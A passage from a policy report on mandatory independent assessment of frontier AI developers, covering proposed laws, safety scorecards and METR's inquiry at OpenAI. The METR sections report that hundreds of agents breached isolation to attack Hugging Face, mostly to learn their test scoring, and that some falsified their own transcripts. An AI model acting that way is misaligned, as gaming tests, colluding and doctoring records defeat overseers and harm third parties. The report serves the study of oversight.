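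CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has since backed a stronger scheme, the independent assessments in the FRONTIER Act. This is the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to the report, but it has not endorsed the whole bill. These positions matter to legislators counting votes because they show what the companies say they would accept, but they are poor evidence of what would work, since each company has an interest in rules that suit its own practices.

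### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
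3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The fourth layer could be useful because a safety team overruled by managers could appeal to directors. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, got results at Peach Bottom only after it took its criticism to the owner's board. But the Accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, and the directors still have a duty to a company with a commercial interest in selling its products.

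The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It sets no qualifications for the external auditor, no test of independence and no duty to publish. A developer could hire a friendly consultant, show the report only to its board and still keep its promise. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

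### California's November report

On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom released an 85-page report that goes well beyond the assessor laws he had signed in September. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, and its design has much in common with the regulatory markets she and Clark proposed. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main change is that the state would set baseline standards and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release.

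Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning IVOs to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. No other design here clearly takes the choice of IVO away from the developer, and the Gujarat experiment gives good reason to try it. But the agency that assigned IVOs would answer to the governor, so a lottery would be safer than letting officials choose.

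State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. This requirement may be more valuable than the power to order a shutdown, since a company can't comply if it has lost track of where its agents are running.

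The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state limit the use of AI to design AI. All of this needs legislation. Newsom is leaving office, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign it.

### The five designs compared

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic | OpenAI | White House Accord | California report |
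|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress in outline, Commerce Department in detail | CAISI | CAISI, for audit methods only | The companies | The state |
| Who licenses the assessor | Commerce Department | A licensing scheme | Nobody | Nobody | The state |
| Who picks the assessor | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Safeguards against shopping | The developer | The company | Possibly the state |
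| Who pays | The developer | A common pool | The developer | Not specified | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing |
| Who can stop a release | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Government, after a bad assessment | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | State officials, in an emergency |

The designs also differ in how much the public learns. The FRONTIER Act requires a redacted report to be published with a reason for each redaction, while the Accord does not require anything to be published. California's report emphasises what regulators see. A regulator with the full text can act on it, but outsiders cannot judge whether the regulator acted properly unless they see much of the text too.

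### Federal law and the states

The June draft would have imposed a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state laws about how companies build AI models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no time limit. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting.

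The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Lawyers could still argue about whether a duty that predates the bill counts as "new". California's SB 813 and AB 1405 might largely survive because they put their obligations on assessors.

Trahan no longer wants the federal law to replace stronger state laws. On November 19 she released an outline of a rewrite that would make it a minimum standard instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed by January will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then control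 both chambers.

Industry groups want one national rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on a December panel that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is very weak evidence about the cost of assessing a handful of frontier developers.

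With a federal floor, states could keep their own assessors working if a president let the federal licensing office fall vacant, as happened to the Election Assistance Commission. The July bill would not let states impose a replacement. This advantage of a floor matters more for assessment than for most regulation.

### How much an assessor could establish

Even when a law requires an assessment, the assessor's access and methods limit how certain the result can be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for stating that certainty.

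At level 1, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At level 2, it needs more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements, so it can judge risks across the company. Depending on the audit, this access can include a model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. At level 3, the assessor would assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and processes. It could rule out serious deception only at level 4.

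Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A level 1 test of the public product would miss a fault like the one in Anthropic's biological safeguards, but a level 2 assessor, who looks at the whole company, would have a fair chance of finding it.

The FRONTIER Act's top tier comes close to level 2, because an IVO has a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff. An ordinary level 1 test could satisfy the Accord. Since levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, a developer determined to deceive its assessor might succeed under any of these designs. Surprise requests and whistleblower protections would have to partly compensate for this weakness.

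Access also has to be safe for the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. Somebody would then have to check that AI, particularly if the developer built it.

A correct assessment can also become misleading within days if the model or its surrounding software changes, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds. The FRONTIER Act's supplementary reports partly address this problem, but only if the IVO learns of the change.

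### What evaluators and other governments ask for

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, the signatories want developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and limit their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff.

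The evaluators who signed would gain work and influence from such standards, but they also know the pressures of the job. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that assessors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they can keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful so that companies will let them back in.

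Giving several groups access might expose more faults, but it would also encourage developers to shop for favorable assessors unless all of the groups can publish. Full editorial control for assessors is therefore a more important demand than access for several groups.

Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. The statement could help smaller countries agree on what to ask of developers they could not pressure alone. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California pool their economic influence. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that an international framework can get far before the United States has a domestic one. He is probably right about compulsory access, because most of the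 leading developers are American, but other countries could still agree on common test methods.

### The case against compulsory assessment

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so even a hundred such investigations would come to at most 0.4% of its spending. Delay could cost a developer far more, but the bill does not require developers to wait for an IVO's report before releasing a model.

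The cost of access is also a serious problem for the assessor. OpenAI provided the $400,000 in access for free, and few nonprofits could easily have paid for it. An assessor that relies on such gifts has another reason not to offend the company. A law could remove that reason by requiring developers to supply a fixed amount of computing power to whoever assesses them.

Box-ticking is hard to prevent. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations that commission an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that their assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan replies that companies can also stage voluntary tests to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Gujarat's experience supports both views, since its compulsory audits were often fictitious until the rules changed. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation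 of American Scientists suggests a cheaper check, which is for evaluators to publish their work so that others in the field can judge its quality.

The methods are also immature. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, which Fathom summarises, stresses that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and computing power it is given. Two competent assessors can therefore get different results from the same model. Fathom responds that the FRONTIER Act writes no test into law, leaves methods to competing IVOs and lets the government revoke an IVO's licence when its methods fail. This keeps the law from going out of date, but it depends on the government's ability to judge the methods.

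Weak methods are a strong argument against letting one assessor's estimate of risk decide whether a model goes on sale, but a much weaker argument against compulsory checks of facts. Legislators could therefore start with those checks and add judgements about risk as the methods improve.

There may also be too few assessors. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say a proper evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, as well as people who understand a company's internal incentives. The FRONTIER Act lets IVOs subcontract specialist work. Its top-tier duty starts a year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the Commerce Department used the full 180 days to write its rules, the duty would probably not begin before September 2028.

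That delay avoids the queue that built up for European medical devices, but the duty never starts if nobody qualifies, so developers would benefit from a shortage of assessors. Fathom, which generally favours a competitive market, concedes that competition fits voluntary assessment more naturally than compulsory assessment. For the few largest developers, a public body or a single institute like INPO may be more realistic than several competing firms.

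### What surveys show

Roughly three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. That support leaves open who should do the testing and what should happen when a model fails.

In a national Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, around seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, well above the shares who chose the government or the companies. The result favours separating the assessor from both. But "independent experts" is a flattering description, and respondents may have pictured university scientists rather than a firm that the developer selects and pays.

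In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked the public and AI experts whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Of 5,410 adults, 58% chose "not far enough", as did 56% of 1,013 experts, even though the experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI in general. The question did not mention assessors, however, and someone who wanted stronger privacy rules would have given the same answer as someone worried about biological weapons.

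The most direct expert survey is older and much smaller. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should commission outside audits of powerful models before releasing them. The respondents were specialists in AI safety and governance, so they don't represent AI researchers as a whole. They were also asked about audits commissioned by the developer, an arrangement that many evaluators now want to change.

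AI has also become an election issue. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The answer is hard to interpret because it combines AI with data centers, and a voter angry about electricity prices might agree without having any opinion on AI safety.

These surveys can show legislators that the public would support a testing requirement, which gives the requirement some input legitimacy, but they can't show that people would accept a particular assessor's judgement. People can easily favour testing when the question mentions no drawbacks. A patient waiting for a medical model, or a worker whose employer depended on a product, might feel differently if an unfamiliar organisation delayed it.

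A better survey would describe a specific assessor and a decision that respondents might dislike, such as delaying a useful model by six months. Researchers could randomly vary who appointed the assessor, who paid it and how much evidence it published, then ask whether respondents accepted the decision. Comparing the groups would show which of these features make people more willing to accept an unwelcome decision.

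## What assessments of AI developers have shown so far

Several outside groups already assess AI developers without a law requiring it. Some grade companies on what they publish, which requires no permission. Others work inside a company on terms the company has accepted. METR did this in August 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and it published an unusually detailed account of its working conditions.

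### Two public scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected company documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, each covering the areas they knew. One area, "existential safety", concerns a company's preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Each expert decided which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

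Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. The experts criticized some safety frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. They advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured openness rather than safety. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which records whether a company discloses a particular piece of information. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. The average score was 37 in the first edition in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while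 xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

| Company | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Points in summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Transparency Index, change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | −5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | −14 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | −6 (Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | −29 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Not scored |
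| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | New in 2025 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | New in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | New in 2025 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | −37 |

### Changes between editions

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means very little, because its score of 2.28 is 0.02 points short of a C+. Assuming five experts graded each area, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had each graded it one step higher in a single area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Since the winter edition, it has also added an expert to the panel and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

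xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, since it lost at least 0.35 points. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, so the experts had less to go on. Only five of the nine companies answered. Five of eight had answered for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

The transparency scores fell partly because the method changed. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies that had never taken part, so the two averages are not fully comparable. The five companies in the table with a score in both years still lost about 18 points on average. At least some of the decline reflects less disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

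The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, also came partly from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the index.

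Meta fell steeply in the transparency index and later rose in the other index. The two results may be consistent. Meta published a fuller safety framework in time for the summer grades, while the transparency score was based on an older model, Llama 4, and on many questions about data and computing power that a safety framework doesn't answer.

### What published documents can establish

Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and whether those promises have changed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger threshold. Anyone can check this by comparing versions of the companies' frameworks. Journalism can add evidence of how companies behave. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but experts marked the company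 down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways.

Readers cannot tell from the grades whether a safeguard works. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. The index lists Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety. When the experts received the evidence in June, Anthropic had not yet disclosed that its biological classifiers had missed all the contractor traffic for most of the previous year. The experts had no way of knowing this, and they gave Anthropic the highest overall grade.

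Still, careful readers of public documents can sometimes identify what needs closer examination. The index advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its models were widely used inside the company, rather than afterwards. The index came out in July, the same month that a model OpenAI had kept for internal research led the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor with inside access could have used the advice to decide what to examine first, although it did not predict the attack.

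A low grade is also ambiguous, because a company that does good work without disclosing it looks the same as one that does no work. For this reason, the institute left out spending on protecting model weights from theft. In the transparency index, a company can earn a point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if they allow a great deal of risk, though the disclosure is still useful because it lets critics challenge them.

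Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results for capabilities and risks but often explain too little for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score highly by reproducing memorized answers, so without this disclosure readers can't tell how much of a published score reflects ability.

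Graders who use public documents need no access, so they avoid the most obvious pressure, but they can have other biases. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and one of the 37 indicators in its index covers endorsement of an October 2025 statement that the institute itself organised. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. Another indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The outside experts could give these two indicators little weight, but a company that rejects the institute's politics could reasonably object to them.

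People also move between assessing AI companies and working for them. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The researchers had already finalized the scores, he left the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. They disclosed all this on the first page, which is about the best a small field can do while the same people are qualified for both jobs.

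Publicity seems to push companies away from the bottom of a ranking more than towards the top. The five companies in the transparency index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

The safety index's latest survey now also includes questions about the independence of companies' outside assessors, covering any financial or governance ties to each assessor and whether the assessor depends on the company commercially. These are the right questions, although the answers again come from the developers.

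### The terms of METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR has worked from different kinds of confidential material at different developers. Its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report started from an argument the company had already written, including passages missing from the public version. At OpenAI, METR started from the records of an incident and had to work out what had happened.

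METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the investigation was arranged. OpenAI brought in METR while still conducting its own investigation. On July 29 the two organizations agreed on seven questions, and two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, began work at OpenAI that evening. They had planned to stay for two days but spent six on the premises, over three visits. They published the report on August 26.

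Their main finding was that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most seem to have been trying to learn how they would be scored on the test they were taking. A search of the transcripts for attempts to warn a human found none, though between three and six agents had briefly considered it.

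Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. This answer is plausible and useful to test designers. It also gives readers a cause other than the company's models or safeguards. OpenAI's request shows how a developer can influence a report through the choice of questions, without changing the answers.

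The agreement excluded some questions that a regulator would probably ask first:

- How well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- How far the security breach had gone
- Whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate
- Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- How training had produced it

METR listed these exclusions in the report, so a careful reader will not mistake its silence for approval.

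OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. When it did, the two organisations tried to agree on wording to describe what was missing. METR could also state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and METR stated that OpenAI had not. Most redactions concerned quantities and technical details that OpenAI regarded as intellectual property. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version of the report contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked where it had done so.

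OpenAI commented on successive drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can check a redaction notice, but they can't tell how a paragraph read before someone softened it. Publishing the developer's comments alongside the final report would help, at least where they contain no secrets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on the same day as METR's report. METR had not seen it, and confirming its claims was outside the agreed scope. The two accounts agree at least on the main model involved. OpenAI blames the incident mostly on an internal research model, and METR estimates that this model ran about 95% of the agents, with the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol running the rest. But because the reports were published together, readers might easily assume that METR had verified OpenAI's claims.

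### How METR found that most of the records were missing

The inquiry may be most useful to other assessments for its simple test of whether the developer has handed over enough data. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. Its staff had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions from them. On August 3, METR proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would have taken substantially more time.

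On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap in the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' main message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. By correcting each other, the two sides established that METR was missing most of the evidence.

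OpenAI invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI's staff found them with a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages. They located the exact action behind 93 and believed they had identified the author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share just under 95%, but that difference is minor compared with the improvement from 30%.

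The extra records also changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified passages, all of which were small experiments and easy to spot. If METR had published after the second visit, its report would have left out the falsification, and readers would have trusted the transcripts more than they should have.

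OpenAI's staff chose the first transcripts by looking for what they already knew about, which is also how Anthropic's assessors overlooked the contractor platforms. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant this selection to mislead anyone, and METR describes the company's staff as forthcoming. A random sample would not depend on what the people choosing it think is important.

Other assessors could use the same method wherever two records should match. For example, to check a developer's classifiers, an assessor could draw conversations at random from a log of everything the developer's models had produced and look up each one in the classifiers' log. If 1% of the traffic bypassed the classifiers, a sample of 300 conversations would include at least one such case 95% of the time. Getting a log that covers every platform is the hard part, but a sample from only the public product would have missed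 Anthropic's contractors.

METR still had to take some things on trust. It could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset. It relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened in an earlier period for which it had almost no records. OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had probably gained the ability to alter it. METR thinks the agents did not alter it, but can't rule this out.

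Shortly before the inquiry began, METR described the access that a thorough incident investigation would need, according to The Decoder. METR had only part of that access in August.

| Access for a thorough inquiry | What METR had in August |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
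| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so its own researchers could not run it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would do the same thing again. A future agreement could allow an assessor to run such a model on an isolated system with the developer present.

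METR had very little power compared with the US National Transportation Safety Board. It needed OpenAI's consent to enter the premises, see evidence, choose its questions and publish its findings. OpenAI consented to much of this, and to more than it had first agreed to, but it could refuse after the next incident, and another company could refuse too.

### When an AI model reads the evidence

The three investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts because there was too much text for them to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If the average were two million, one person reading without a break would need around 15 years to read 1,300 transcripts. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

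The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's submission to Hugging Face had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

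GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR saw no sign of lying in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed any. The Next Web reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the investigators had left so much of the reading to AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

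These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the searching in the test with 100 random messages. But OpenAI repeated the second-visit test with a larger sample and also found most of the activity missing, so that result is fairly solid. The figures on motives are much less reliable. The model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and reported that 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The general conclusion is probably right because many other records support it, but the exact number is too uncertain to rely on.

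An assessor could reduce the conflict of interest by using a model from another developer. OpenAI probably would not want a competitor's service to process its confidential transcripts, but the assessor could run a model with published weights on OpenAI's computers, though that model might be less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessor could also have two unrelated models read the same sample and have people read the passages on which the models disagree. This would at least show how much the results depend on the reader.

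### Money and the pressure to keep access

METR took no fee for the inquiry, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The Next Web concluded that the tool, the subject and the funder were the same company. OpenAI did fund the computing, but it did not pay for the investigators' work. The inquiry still depended on OpenAI, because without the free computing three people could not have done the work in six days, or perhaps at all.

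OpenAI also had to raise the limits on how quickly the investigators could use its models, and paying more might not have been enough to get those higher limits. A developer could therefore hamper an inquiry just by leaving its ordinary limits in place.

METR acknowledged feeling pressure because its work depends on good relationships with developers, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected decisions they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

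This admission is strong evidence because it goes against METR's interest. METR's Rif Saurous spoke in California about the pressure on assessors in general, but here an assessor acknowledged that the pressure had influenced a particular report. The assessor's reasons were also partly public-spirited. Even an assessor that cares only about safety has a reason to be tactful, because the public learns less about the next incident if developers stop inviting investigators.

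A no-fee policy solves only part of the problem. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, because she sees a risk of repeating the bond-rating business's mistakes. A pool could have paid for METR's computing and would have let METR buy some of it elsewhere, but it could not have got the investigators into OpenAI's offices. As long as developers can choose whether to admit assessors, assessors will have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

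### From short visits to embedded evaluators

After the summer's attacks, the chief executives of leading AI companies committed to evaluations by independent outsiders. California's governor asked his panel of experts to consider whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. In November, OpenAI reached an agreement with four outside organisations.

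Apollo Research's published terms improve on METR's in one important respect: they bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under METR's terms in August, OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. But Apollo's terms also require OpenAI to attest to what employees say, which seems stricter than letting the assessor report such conversations subject to redaction, as METR could. If an employee said that a manager had ignored a warning, the claim might be hard to establish without the company's help, and a note that OpenAI had declined to attest to it would not tell readers much.

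METR needed three visits, two written proposals and a statistical argument to get the transcripts it wanted, and each visit ended with some leads unfinished. Continuing access would have avoided much of this trouble. Evaluators who stay for months can learn where a company keeps its records and notice when something is missing. They could also draw random samples without warning if their contract lets them search the systems themselves. If they have to ask staff for each dataset, as METR did, they may spend much of their time waiting.

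The longer relationship also gives the evaluator more to lose. METR had six days at stake and still considered future invitations when choosing its words. An organisation with staff permanently inside OpenAI would have to consider the risk to its whole programme before publishing something damaging. A fixed-term contract that the developer could not end early would help until it came up for renewal. Regular public statements, on dates fixed in advance, of what the evaluators had requested and received would also help readers, because the developer would then find it harder to reduce access quietly.

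Individual evaluators need protection, and so do their employers. The experts who advised California in November recommended extending the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Lawmakers could name embedded evaluators in the law, because someone who works at one organisation under an agreement with another may not count as a contractor of either.

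## How national security limits AI disclosure and oversight

Even a contract as favourable as Apollo's cannot authorise an evaluator to see classified material or to publish what a security agency wants kept secret. Some of these limits come from public statutes, and others come from agreements and test results that governments keep secret, so outsiders learn about them largely from leaks and anonymous officials.

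### Redactions by developers and assessors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers remove passages from the safety frameworks and transparency reports they publish. A redaction must be necessary to comply with the law or to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". The act does not define national security, and the company's own lawyers decide whether a passage would endanger it, without having to ask any official.

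The developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A framework might state, for example, that the developer cut two paragraphs about testing its biological safeguards because they would help attackers. Readers would learn the subject of the missing paragraphs, but not whether the tests went well.

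The rule that developers keep unredacted originals for five years preserves evidence for an investigation after an accident. A developer that redacted a framework in January 2026 would have to keep the original until January 2031. But the act does not clearly list destroying the original early among the violations that carry a fine, so the rule may be hard to enforce.

SB 813 gives independent verification organizations (IVOs) a similar right to redact their annual reports. The enacted text on GovBuddy lists the same grounds, including trade secrets and national security. IVOs have the same duties to explain redactions and keep the full text for five years.

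SB 53's clause covers documents that a developer publishes, while SB 813's covers the report that an IVO sends to the legislature and to the agency that designated it. An IVO can therefore withhold passages from the agency that supervises it. It has to explain these omissions only in a "published version" of the report, and SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the report. When the agency writes its designation criteria in 2027, it could try to close this gap by requiring IVOs to submit the full text.

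### Filings that the public cannot request

Developers send some of their SB 53 reports only to the state, and the California Legislature exempted these from the state's public-records law. The exemption covers reports of critical incidents, summaries of risks from internal use, and warnings from employees who work on safety. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

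Legislators do not automatically see these filings either. The Attorney General or the emergency office may forward incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets and national security. The provision does not mention the summaries of internal use, so legislators have no obvious way to get them other than a subpoena.

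From January 2027, the emergency office must also give legislators a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that readers could identify one even from a count of incidents, especially if newspapers have covered an incident. The office therefore has reason to keep the report vague.

Secrecy makes the most sense while attackers can still exploit a fault. But California's exemption never expires, so a report on a fault that a developer fixed in 2026 will still be exempt from disclosure in 2036. Congress tied secrecy to a deadline when it gave audit firms 12 months to fix their quality controls, and California could do something similar.

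### Military and intelligence uses

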